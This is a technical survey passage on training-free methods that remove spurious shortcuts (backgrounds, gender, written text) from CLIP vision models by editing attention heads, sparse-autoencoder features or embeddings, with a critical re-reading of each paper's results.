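The features come from a language model. Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the true visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, as pairs of short phrases. For a pair $(a,b)$, such as a long beak and a short beak, they encode both phrases with CLIP's text encoder $M_{\text{text}}$ and take the difference, scaled to length 1:

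$$u=\frac{M_{\text{text}}(a)-M_{\text{text}}(b)}{\lVert M_{\text{text}}(a)-M_{\text{text}}(b)\rVert}$$

They then add the class head's component along $u$ to its contribution $c$:

$$c\leftarrow c+\langle c,u\rangle\,u$$

The component along $u$ is now twice as large. This operation comes from RoboShot (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*), which applies it to the whole image embedding. Doubling strengthens the head's evidence even when it favors the wrong class, so it helps only if that evidence usually favors the right one.

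LTC repeats the step for every pair of phrases. RoboShot first makes its directions perpendicular, but the LTC algorithm, as Yeo and colleagues print it, does not. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a contribution along the first ends up with 2.5 times its original component in that direction. Several similar phrases would therefore amplify a feature more than one phrase would.

The choice of phrases also matters. Yeo and colleagues give "water background" and "land background" as their example of a pair to inject, but injecting it would strengthen the shortcut. Adila and colleagues use the same pair as an example of a harmful feature to remove. Yeo and colleagues' example is probably a mistake in the text, since the full prompt is meant to elicit true differences between the birds.

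Injection can correct a prediction without weakening the shortcut. Suppose a waterbird on land gets +0.3 from a class head, −0.5 from a shortcut head and +0.1 from everything else. The total is −0.1, so CLIP predicts "landbird". If injection doubles the class head's score, the total becomes +0.2 and the prediction is correct. But the background still contributes −0.5, which could be enough to make the prediction wrong on an image with a less distinct bird.

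### Results on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues tested LTC on three OpenCLIP backbones, with true background labels and with labels that CLIP predicted.

| | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, LTC | Worst group, predicted labels | Average: unedited, LTC, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 73.3% | 61.8% | 72.1%, 74.6%, 72.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.3%, 84.1%, 84.0% |
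| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 71.3% | 73.7% | 69.5%, 74.9%, 77.4% |

With true labels, worst-group accuracy rose by 23.6, 30.1 and 21.0 points. According to the abstracts of both versions, the gain over other training-free methods is more than 50%. If this means percentage points, it matches only the comparison with Ortho-Cali on ViT-H/14, where Ortho-Cali lowered worst-group accuracy to 18.1%, 53.2 points below LTC.

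The result for ViT-H/14 depends heavily on GPT-4o's phrases. Across three sets of phrases, worst-group accuracy averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the 71.3% in the table is above that average. The average was 74.4% for ViT-L/14 (standard deviation 2.9 points) and 73.6% for ViT-B/16 (0.5 points).

On ViT-B/16, the improvement probably came with lower accuracy in other groups. Average accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, or about 145 test images. If the worst group was landbirds on water, as it was when Gandelsman and colleagues tested a model of this size, that group gained at least 530 correct answers, so the other three together must have lost almost 400. The same calculation for ViT-L/14 gives almost no net loss in the other groups.

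### How much of the gain comes from removing the shortcut

Yeo and colleagues also applied the two corrections separately. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, then how many points higher the average accuracy is.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.7% (22.4) | 44.5% (27.8) | 50.3% (19.2) |
| Ablation only | 62.5% (13.1) | 51.8% (23.2) | 60.5% (11.6) |
| Injection only | 67.3% (6.6) | 72.9% (10.1) | 69.7% (5.3) |
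| Both | 73.3% (1.3) | 74.6% (9.6) | 71.3% (3.6) |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% (35.7) | 15.2% (42.4) | 43.1% (11.3) |
| Injection into the whole embedding | 45.6% (23.6) | 45.2% (26.6) | 42.8% (21.8) |

Injection usually contributes more to the total gain than ablation, but their exact shares depend on which is counted first, because their effects overlap. On ViT-L/14, ablation adds 7.3 points to the unedited model (24% of the total gain) but only 1.7 points after injection (6%). Ablation's share ranges from 8% to 49% on ViT-H/14 and from 25% to 54% on ViT-B/16.

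Most of LTC's improvement on the larger models therefore seems to come from increasing the bird's contribution, while the background's contribution stays in the sum. The prediction margins (the difference in probability between the two classes) support this. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, they moved towards the right answer for images with matching backgrounds as well as mismatched ones, whereas removing the shortcut alone would tend to reduce the margins on matching images.

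This distinction may not matter to a user who only wants better worst-group accuracy, but it matters for the claim that LTC locates and removes the shortcut, because only the ablation result tests that claim directly. In that test, choosing heads from the model's mistakes has no clear advantage over choosing them from descriptions. Compared with Yeo and colleagues' own re-run of TextSpan, LTC's ablation did about as well on ViT-B/16, 10.0 points worse on ViT-L/14 and 1.8 points better on ViT-H/14. LTC required fewer human decisions, and on ViT-L/14 it removed only one head.

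The last two rows of the table show that the location of the edit matters. Injecting the same features into the whole embedding lowered worst-group accuracy on two backbones and barely changed it on the third. One likely reason is that phrases about waterbirds also partly match watery scenes, so amplifying these features everywhere also amplifies background information. The class heads contain less of that information.

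The random heads are a less useful control than they appear. Editing three random heads out of 384 would normally change little, but here it cut worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 from 44.5% to 15.2%, so the draw probably included some very influential heads. The result shows that editing the wrong heads can do great harm. But the control combines ablation and injection, so it doesn't show how much harm either would do alone on random heads.

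### Heads that link the background with the bird

LTC's shortcut heads are not the main heads for recognising backgrounds. To find the main background heads, Yeo and colleagues asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, then looked for the heads that ranked highest when it answered correctly. In ViT-B/16, this identified head 6 of layer 11, whose TextSpan descriptions mention the Namib Desert, Alaskan mountains and Monaco. The leading shortcut head was head 10 of layer 10.

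They then ablated each set of heads and measured two abilities.

- When CLIP had to name the background, ablating the background heads lowered accuracy much more than ablating the shortcut heads.
- When CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, with prompts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean", ablating the shortcut heads lowered accuracy only slightly.

Yeo and colleagues conclude that the shortcut heads encode the association between background and bird, not the background itself. If so, removing these heads can eliminate the shortcut while leaving the model able to recognise beaches and forests. Removing heads because their descriptions mention places is more likely to destroy that ability.

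The result of the first comparison follows partly from the selection, since they chose the background heads for their role in naming backgrounds. The more informative result is that CLIP could still name both things without the shortcut heads. But other heads may encode the same background information, in which case losing one copy would do little harm.

A simpler possibility is that such a head responds to water but writes its output mainly along the direction that separates "waterbird" from "landbird", and only weakly along the direction that separates "water" from "land". Removing it would then change CLIP's answers about birds but barely change those about backgrounds.

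Another possibility is that these heads carry a mixture of bird and background features. Yeo and colleagues had a model caption the images, then measured how much each word contributed to a head's match with the caption. They used SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs that produced it. Class heads matched words for birds, background heads matched words for habitats, and shortcut heads matched both. In ViT-L/14, the top words for the shortcut head were "beak", "warbler" and "gull", with "bamboo", "lake" and "forest" further down. TextSpan's descriptions of the same head mention dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats, so someone looking for location heads would probably have passed over it. If the head carries much information about birds, that would help explain why ablating it achieved so little.

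Waterbirds would allow a direct test. One could paste the same bird onto several backgrounds, then several birds onto the same background, and record how the head's score changes in each case.

### Gender and occupation

On GenderBias-VL, Yeo and colleagues chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested the edit on the other 152. The occupations have no mismatched groups like those in Waterbirds, so they used the ten most biased of the 25 in place of such a group. The table gives the average accuracy gap between men and women, in points, for the ten worst test occupations and for all test occupations.

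| | ViT-B/16: ten worst, all | ViT-L/14: ten worst, all | ViT-H/14: ten worst, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.0, 16.3 | 54.7, 12.9 | 67.7, 15.2 |
| Ablation only | 43.9, 10.9 | 43.7, 10.7 | 59.5, 12.4 |
| Injection only | 18.2, 10.7 | 24.8, 10.3 | 30.3, 10.6 |
| Both | 10.0, 9.4 | 18.0, 9.8 | 27.4, 10.1 |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5, 12.2 | 35.3, 14.6 | 33.4, 15.0 |

The gaps for the ten worst occupations fell sharply, but editing random heads also cut them by a third to more than a half, which was more than ablating the chosen heads did. These occupations had the largest gaps before editing, so almost any edit that changes the predictions will tend to shrink them. The gaps can also shrink because CLIP gets worse at recognising the favored gender.

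The averages over all occupations are more reliable, and on these the full edit clearly beat the random one on every backbone. Ablation alone achieved more than half of the improvement. The remaining gap may be entirely due to chance. If CLIP recognised 85% of both men and women in every occupation, chance would still produce an average gap of about 10 points, assuming 17 independent images per occupation and gender.

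A second test used image retrieval. CLIP ranks images by their similarity to a text, and MaxSkew@K measures how far the top $K$ images depart from an equal split between the genders $G$:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K=\max_{g\in G}\ \log\frac{r_{g,K}}{1/|G|}$$

Here $r_{g,K}$ is the share of the top $K$ images that show gender $g$. The value is 0 for an equal split and, with two genders, about 0.69 if all the images show one gender. Yeo and colleagues multiply this value by 100. For the top ten images, averaged over all occupations, LTC reduced it from 29.9 to 21.9 on ViT-B/16, from 27.1 to 21.4 on ViT-L/14 and from 28.3 to 22.6 on ViT-H/14. Ten images drawn at random from a large, balanced collection would average about 21, so LTC left little measurable skew beyond what chance would produce.

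Yeo and colleagues ran a harder test on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, by reusing the heads they had chosen on GenderBias-VL. They retrieved 1,000 faces for prompts such as "A photo of a evil person", covering ten concepts. They used only ablation, because there are no classes whose features they could inject. Removing the shortcut heads reduced skew on these new images and prompts from 31.3 to 16.8 on ViT-B/16, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 on ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 on ViT-H/14.

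The main gender head in ViT-L/14 was head 4 of the last layer. The heads that recognise gender also connected it with occupations, whereas Waterbirds had separate heads for such links. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because a background fills much of the picture, while gender is a property of the person and takes up less space.

Yasser and colleagues found the same head using text descriptions and real photographs. Head numbers correspond only if both groups used the same trained weights, which is likely because their descriptions of the head are similar. The agreement is good evidence that this head matters for gender. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* also uses labelled inputs to find heads that encode demographic information, then sets their activations to zero or replaces them with demographic prototypes.

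Strengthening the class heads may reduce one shortcut by making the model rely more on another. On this task, the words that best matched these heads included "office", "desk" and "laboratory" equipment such as computers and monitors. These are often good clues to an occupation, but they may be missing from a photo of a lawyer outdoors.

### The labels it needs

LTC needs images labelled with both the class and the spurious attribute to select heads. The variant with predicted labels doesn't need the attribute labels, but it still needs the true classes to identify the model's mistakes. This variant matched the original on GenderBias-VL. On Waterbirds, it did slightly better on the two larger backbones and 11.5 points worse on ViT-B/16.

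Yeo and colleagues report that 20% of the labelled images can be enough to find the best heads. On Waterbirds, that is about 48 of the 240 mismatched images. As they added images, ViT-L/14 reached its best result early, ViT-H/14 somewhat later and ViT-B/16 only towards the end.

The difference comes from how clearly one head dominates. In the larger models, a single head can account for almost 60% of the top places, so a few dozen images are enough to identify it. In ViT-B/16, LTC's class head (head 5 of layer 11) often ranked first on both misclassified and correctly classified images, so the subtraction cancels much of its score. If the scores point towards the predicted class, its frequent top rank on misclassified images means that many of the mistakes involve misidentifying the bird, which LTC's argument leaves out.

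Once LTC has chosen the heads, it applies the same edit to every image and needs no further labels. One can also apply the edit on top of a trained classifier, or reuse the heads on another dataset with a similar shortcut, although the heads chosen on Waterbirds raised accuracy on CounterAnimal by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

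## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features inside the encoder

The shortcut attention head that LTC found in ViT-L/14 responded to birds as well as habitats, so ablating it removes some information about both. Sparse-autoencoder features are smaller units than attention heads, and ideally each one represents a single concept. In April 2025, Joseph and colleagues removed such features from the tokens partway through CLIP's image encoder.

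The experiments used CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 49,152 features each. For most layers, they compared several SAEs: one with a sparsity penalty and one or two TopK SAEs, all trained on ImageNet, plus one or two TopK SAEs trained on the task's own images.

### Choosing the features

Let $D_A$ be the training images labelled as having the spurious attribute and $D_{\bar A}$ the others. At layer $l$, the edit removes every feature whose average activation is higher on the first set by more than a threshold $\tau$:

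$$F^{l}=\left\{\,j\ \middle|\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\big[f^l_j(x)\big]>\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}\big[f^l_j(x)\big]+\tau\right\}$$

The attribute is blond hair on CelebA, where the task is to predict gender, and a water background on Waterbirds. The edit sets the selected activations to zero, in one layer at a time. The paper doesn't mention whether the SAE's reconstruction error is added back. It probably is, because many of the edits leave accuracy exactly unchanged, which would be unlikely if every token had been replaced by an imperfect copy.

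A low threshold removes many features, including some that have little to do with the attribute, and a high one removes few or none. Joseph and colleagues tried values from one millionth to 1 on validation images and used two rules to choose among them. Under the strict rule, they chose the threshold that did best on overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed a drop of up to 4% in the other groups.

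### Results by layer

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images for the best SAE at each layer. Without any edit, this accuracy is 77.8% on CelebA and 22.4% on Waterbirds.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
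| 3 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 23.8% |

On CelebA, editing any layer improved worst-group accuracy under both rules. If the worst group has 180 images, the best strict edit adds six correct answers and the best relaxed edit adds 16. The relaxed edit at layer 9 also raised overall accuracy from 92.8% to 94.7%, so the other groups lost almost no accuracy.

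The edits worked much less well on Waterbirds. Under the strict rule, the worst group improved at only five of the 12 layers, and the best gain was 14 images out of 642. The SAEs trained on Waterbirds itself changed nothing at any layer under this rule. The paper's main table makes the edit at layer 2 look better than it was because it combines the results of two SAEs. One reached 24.6% accuracy in the worst group and 69.0% overall, while the other reached 72.0% overall but lowered the worst group to 21.7%.

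The relaxed rule did better, but its effect varied by layer. At layer 5, the worst group gained 91 correct answers and the other three groups together lost about 18. At layer 3, the worst group gained 74 and the others lost about 71, which looks more like a shift towards answering "waterbird" than a weaker shortcut. The paper doesn't give the accuracies of all four groups, which would distinguish the two explanations. Some thresholds also worked on the validation images but not on the test images. With one of the SAEs trained on Waterbirds, the relaxed edit at layer 1 lowered worst-group accuracy to 19.2%.

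As a control, Joseph and colleagues removed random SAE features. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 77.2% and 78.9% on CelebA and between 22.1% and 22.6% on Waterbirds. The larger gains therefore depend on which features the edit removes.

The other control applied the same selection rules to the model's own neurons, which here seem to be the 768 coordinates of a token. On Waterbirds, this had no effect at any layer under either rule. On CelebA, it reached 78.9% under the strict rule and 80.6% under the relaxed one. SAE features clearly did better, though the comparison favors them somewhat because their figures are the best of up to five dictionaries, while each layer has only one set of neurons. The comparison doesn't establish whether the smaller gains exceed noise.

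There is little other evidence to compare with the Waterbirds result. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) planned to score SAEs by how well they remove the same shortcut, but dropped the score because the three vision models it tested didn't seem to use the shortcut.

### Does a background separate best in early layers?

Joseph and colleagues noticed that the best layers for Waterbirds (2 and 5) come before the best layers for CelebA (7 to 9). They suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background is easiest to remove early, before the forward pass entangles it with other features. A local cue such as blond hair, they suggest, is easier to separate in later layers.

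The relaxed results fit this fairly well. The gains on Waterbirds are largest between layers 3 and 6 and have nearly vanished by layer 9, where the gains on CelebA peak. The strict results are much weaker evidence, since the best and worst layers for CelebA differ by only four images.

But entanglement may not be the right explanation. Gentile and colleagues removed background directions from the last four layers of ViT-L/14 and gained 22.7 points. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) splits a scene's embedding into foreground and background parts, using the fact that embeddings in models like CLIP are close to additive. If that works on the final embedding, backgrounds can't be too entangled with everything else to separate by the end of the encoder.

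Another explanation is the route the information takes. In the early layers, few SAE features are active on the class token, and their number rises around layers 6 and 7. Before then, the background is presumably still in the patch tokens, and removing it there stops the class token from collecting it. After layer 11, the encoder discards the patch tokens, so editing them there does nothing. One could test this by editing only the patch tokens, or only the class token, at each layer.

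### How many features can steer the output

A feature can respond to water without having much influence on CLIP's answer. To find out how many features do have influence, Joseph and colleagues turned them up instead of off. They had CLIP match images against a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which gives each word $v$ a probability $P_i(v)$ for image $i$. They then set one feature to a high value on all patches and recorded the new probabilities $\tilde P_i(v)$. The feature's steerability over $N$ images is

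$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\right)^2$$

If a feature moves all the probability in equal shares onto $n$ words that had almost none before, then $S_f$ is about $n\cdot(1/n)^2=1/n$. A score near 1 means the feature pushes CLIP towards a single word. The cut-off of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words.

In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 passed the cut-off, and about 100 of them steered CLIP almost perfectly to one word. One feature produced "dragon" for any image. Another, for "apache", spread the probability over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Across the deeper layers, 10–15% of features were steerable.

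The share of neurons that can be steered is similar to the share of SAE features, but there are far fewer neurons. A quarter of the features in layer 11 (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) gave access to about 50. That is more words per neuron than per feature, so the SAE's advantage in this test comes from the size of its dictionary.

Edits of this kind also affect larger systems that include CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that changing SAE features in CLIP's image encoder steers the answers of LLaVA. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to produce sparse features, then connects it to a language model. In that system, the effect of steering grew in proportion to the number of features changed and the strength of the change.

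Steerability doesn't indicate which features to remove, though. A feature that produces "dragon" at an extreme setting may contribute nothing to ordinary predictions. Similarly, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Interpretability* that the features that matter most for reconstructing CLIP's activations need not be the ones that help with a task. Amplifying all of an image's active features raised zero-shot accuracy by at most 4.1 points on nine datasets, while amplifying features selectively in an upper-bound experiment raised it by up to 21.4 points. The choice of features therefore matters a great deal, and comparing average activations is a fairly crude way to make it.

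### Written words as a shortcut

The same method worked much better on another cue, text in the image. On the web, words in an image often name what it shows, as on a product label or a shop sign. A model trained on captions can therefore improve its predictions by reading these words, but it will then make mistakes when they don't match the object.

Soon after CLIP's release, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of it with a convolutional encoder. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), describes neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the picture as a piggy bank. In an example that The Decoder reproduced,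 CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

OpenAI named these "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper. In the terms used for Waterbirds, an attacked image belongs to a mismatched group.

### Removing text features

To find the features that respond to writing, Joseph and colleagues made a copy of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and added a misleading word to each image in the copy. They compared average activations on the two versions using the same rule as before, with $\tau=1$, but only in the last layer. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. Two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1, so the added features are probably related to the original ones.

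The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Removing them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The three test sets are mostly photographs of objects with a misleading word on a sticky note. The table compares the edit with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token and puts it before the class name in the prompt (*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, 2023).

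| | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | PAINT (110 images) | Disentangling (about 180 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, the SAE edit led only on PAINT, by about one image, although Joseph and colleagues describe their result as state of the art. Still, it came close to a method designed for this one problem. The two are easy to combine because one changes the text side of CLIP and the other the image side.

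### The attention heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, published later in 2025, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced how written words reach the class token. They trained two linear classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word written over it. Object accuracy rose gradually through the network. Word accuracy stayed low in the first half, rose abruptly in the second and passed 99% by the last layer, in all five model sizes they tested.

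They then looked for the heads responsible. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight that a head gives to patch $t$ when it updates the class token, the head's typographic attention score is the share of that weight that falls on patches with writing:

$$T=\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t}\alpha_t}$$

They computed the score over 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom edge. In ViT-B, a few attention heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The added word became readable from the class token only after the first of these heads.

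A high score shows where a head looks, but not what it passes on. The selection therefore also tests each head's effect:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Take the next head and set its contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already chosen.
3. Keep the head in the set if accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images improves, and skip it otherwise.
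4. Stop when accuracy on clean images has fallen by one point, or after ten skips in a row.

This procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 in ViT-L. (Hufe and colleagues report 288 heads for ViT-L, but 24 layers of 16 heads make 384.) The edit happens during the forward pass and does not change the patch tokens.

Accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, 15 to 22 on PAINT and 9 to 31 on Disentangling, depending on the model. It fell by at most 0.7 points on clean ImageNet-100 images. For ViT-B, the gains on the three sets were 12.0, 14.5 and 31.1 points, compared with 6, 4 and 25 for the SAE edit. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the smaller units work better here.

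Hufe and colleagues also tried the method on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading words to the images lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit brought it back to 81.4%.

The edited models lose much of their ability to read, with accuracy on a word-recognition test falling by 8 to 30 points. A simpler defence is to detect any writing in the image and blur it. Blurring was more accurate than the head edit on attacked ImageNet-100 images for all five models, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and 10.8 on the second-largest model, with almost no loss on clean images. However, it has to be run on every new image, while the head edit is done once.

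### Do text heads need a dictionary?

Two papers from 2026 by the same group improve on the selection of heads, and together they help to show how much a learned dictionary contributes. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, use no dictionary at all. They draw random directions in a head's output space and ask which patches push the output along each one. If $V_j$ is the component of patch $j$ along the direction, its influence is

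$$g_j=\alpha_j\,(V_j-F),\qquad F=\sum_k\alpha_kV_k$$

This is positive when paying more attention to patch $j$ would strengthen the output in that direction. A head counts as a text head if patches with writing account for an unusually large share of the positive influence, averaged over many random directions. The search takes less than a minute per model.

The second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate sparse dictionary for each head. One of its two selection scores is clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. Text features have low clarity because the images that activate them have little in common besides writing. Clarity requires no labels or added words. A gated version of the edit suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with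 its output on text-free images.

| Average over five CLIP models | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55.1% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Hufe and colleagues, re-run | 66.1% | 70.9% | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| The same, gated | 67.7% | 68.4% | 76.8% | 81.4% |

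The re-run used less data than the original experiment, which averaged 68.5%, 72.2% and 70.7% on the three attacked sets. With random directions, the method averaged 71.7%, 74.7% and 78.7%, so the dictionaries gave no consistent advantage.

An appendix to the second paper supports this. Liu and colleagues removed heads of ViT-B/16 one at a time and checked how well different scores had predicted the effect. A score based on text attribution had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the true effect when it used the dictionaries and 0.65 when it used gradients directly. Clarity did best, at 0.71, but it does depend on having a dictionary for each head. With one dictionary for the whole layer, its correlation fell to 0.49.

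In the same appendices, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16. These heads therefore seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it can be read.

None of this protects systems that use the patch tokens, as LLaVA does, because text information remains in them. In the first of the two papers, Liu and colleagues zeroed text heads in the vision encoders of seven models that answer questions about images. Accuracy on attacked images rose by only 0.0 to 1.7 points, although they describe the gain as "substantial" in the abstract.

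### Why text came out more easily than backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues used the same rule to select text features and background features for removal, but removal worked well for text and poorly for backgrounds. They don't explain the difference, so the explanation below is an inference from how they set up the two experiments.

The most likely reason is the choice of images to compare. For text, the two sets contain the same photographs with and without a word, so any difference in average activation comes from the word. The two sets for Waterbirds differ in their birds as well as their backgrounds. In the standard training set, about 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, compared with less than 2% of the images with land. A feature with an activation of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, whatever the background, would therefore have averages that differ by about 0.84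 between the two sets. For a perfect water detector, the difference would be 1. A threshold below 0.84 would remove both features, so the model would lose evidence about the bird as well as the background.

As printed, the rule also works in only one direction. It selects features that are more active on images with water, but the worst group is waterbirds on land. Those images contain little water, so switching off water features should barely affect them and should mainly help landbirds on water. One of the layer 2 SAEs fits this pattern, with 182 more correct answers overall but five fewer in the worst group. The paper's examples of selected features also include land backgrounds, so Joseph and colleagues may sometimes have applied the rule both ways. The problem doesn't arise for the other two cues, blond hair and written words, because they are present in the images that CLIP gets wrong.

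The benchmarks also differ. Every image in the three typographic test sets contains a misleading word, so removing text can hardly reduce accuracy there, and the harm appears only on other data. In Waterbirds, half of the test images have a background that helps classification. An edit that weakens the background cue will cause some of these images to be misclassified, and the strict rule may then reject the edit.

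Finally, text may really be easier to isolate than backgrounds. Text enters the class token late and through a few heads, while a background covers much of the image and probably reaches the class token by many routes. This explanation is the least certain, because Hufe and colleagues traced words and objects through the layers but not backgrounds.

It can't be the full explanation, because the method in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* made large gains on backgrounds in ViT-B/32, the architecture Joseph and colleagues used. A fairer test of SAE features would select them the way the text experiment did, by comparing activations for the same bird on land and on water, and then remove those that respond to either background.

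## Removing concepts from the finished image embedding

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* made its gains on backgrounds by editing CLIP's finished image embedding. No layers run after the edit, so it can't trigger self-repair. It also needs only the embeddings, not access to the encoder. But the embedding combines everything CLIP has found in the image into a single vector, where the cue and the class may be entangled.

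DIAL (Disentangle, Identify, And Label-free removal) tries to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. Yalavarthi and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The user supplies a set of image embeddings and the names of the spurious attributes. (A variant, DIAL+, looks for the attributes itself.)

### How DIAL chooses features

DIAL uses a Matryoshka SAE with eight features per coordinate, or 4,096 features for ViT-B/32 and 6,144 for ViT-L/14. It chooses features for each attribute $a$ in three steps.

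1. CLIP compares every image with a prompt that names the attribute and with the negation of that prompt. This splits the images into a set $P_a$ that seems to show the attribute and a set $N_a$ that doesn't.
2. Each feature $j$ gets a score. If $z_{i,j}$ is its activation on image $i$, $n_j$ is its direction and $t_a$ is the text embedding of the attribute, the score is

$$S_j=\left(\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{i\in P_a}z_{i,j}-\frac{1}{|N_a|}\sum_{i\in N_a}z_{i,j}\right)\cos(n_j,t_a)$$

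3. DIAL ranks the features by $|S_j|$ and keeps as many as it takes to reach a fixed share $\alpha$ of the total.

Images in $P_a$ match the attribute's text better than images in $N_a$ do. When the directions have length 1, the score $S_j$ is the part of that difference that comes from feature $j$.

If four features score 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a share of 0.65 would keep the first two. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that choosing features by share worked better than keeping a fixed number. They suggest that an SAE may need many features for a varied attribute, such as a land background, and only a few for a simple one, such as a patch of color.

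DIAL adapts its score from one that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used on language models. That paper trained a linear classifier on labelled text to recognise the unwanted concept, and used the classifier's weights where DIAL uses $t_a$. DIAL avoids labels by using CLIP's text encoder twice, once to split the images and once to compare directions.

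Only the first use seems to help. The table gives worst-group accuracy with each half of the score alone and with both.

| | Activation difference | Text similarity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 68.85% | 50.29% | 68.69% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 52.68% | 48.12% | 52.82% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 85.39% | 85.35% | 85.24% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 83.33% | 82.78% | 83.47% |
| ISIC | 68.42% | 55.84% | 68.42% |
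| COVID-19 | 48.28% | 34.48% | 48.28% |

The activation difference alone does as well as the full score on all four datasets. Text similarity alone does much worse on three of them, and on COVID-19 it lowers worst-group accuracy below the unedited model's 44.83%. One likely reason is that image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space, so the angle between an image feature and a sentence is weak evidence of what the feature responds to.

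Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, also had poor results when they relied on text. They edited the finished embeddings of ViT-B/16 to remove gender from CelebA searches, and measured the KL divergence between the gender mix of the top 500 images and that of the whole dataset, where 0 is ideal. Without editing, the divergence was 0.114. They first chose features whose values tracked an image's similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a male", and projecting these out raised it to 0.165. Projecting out features chosen by comparing their values on labelled images of men and women lowered it to 0.035.

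Joseph and colleagues tried comparing average activations in the encoder's inner layers, but this failed on Waterbirds, probably because water and waterbirds go together in the training images. DIAL has an advantage on this dataset because it chooses which images to edit by comparing them with one another, so its set of embeddings must include the test images. In the Waterbirds test set, each class has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so a feature that responds only to the bird should have about the same average on both backgrounds. Photographs collected in the wild wouldn't be balanced this way.

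### Removing a subspace

DIAL pools the features it chose for all the attributes and computes their mean direction. It gives each feature a weight that grows with its similarity to this mean, drops the features with the lowest weights, and multiplies the remaining directions by their weights. It then removes the embedding's component in the subspace they span, with strength $\lambda$.

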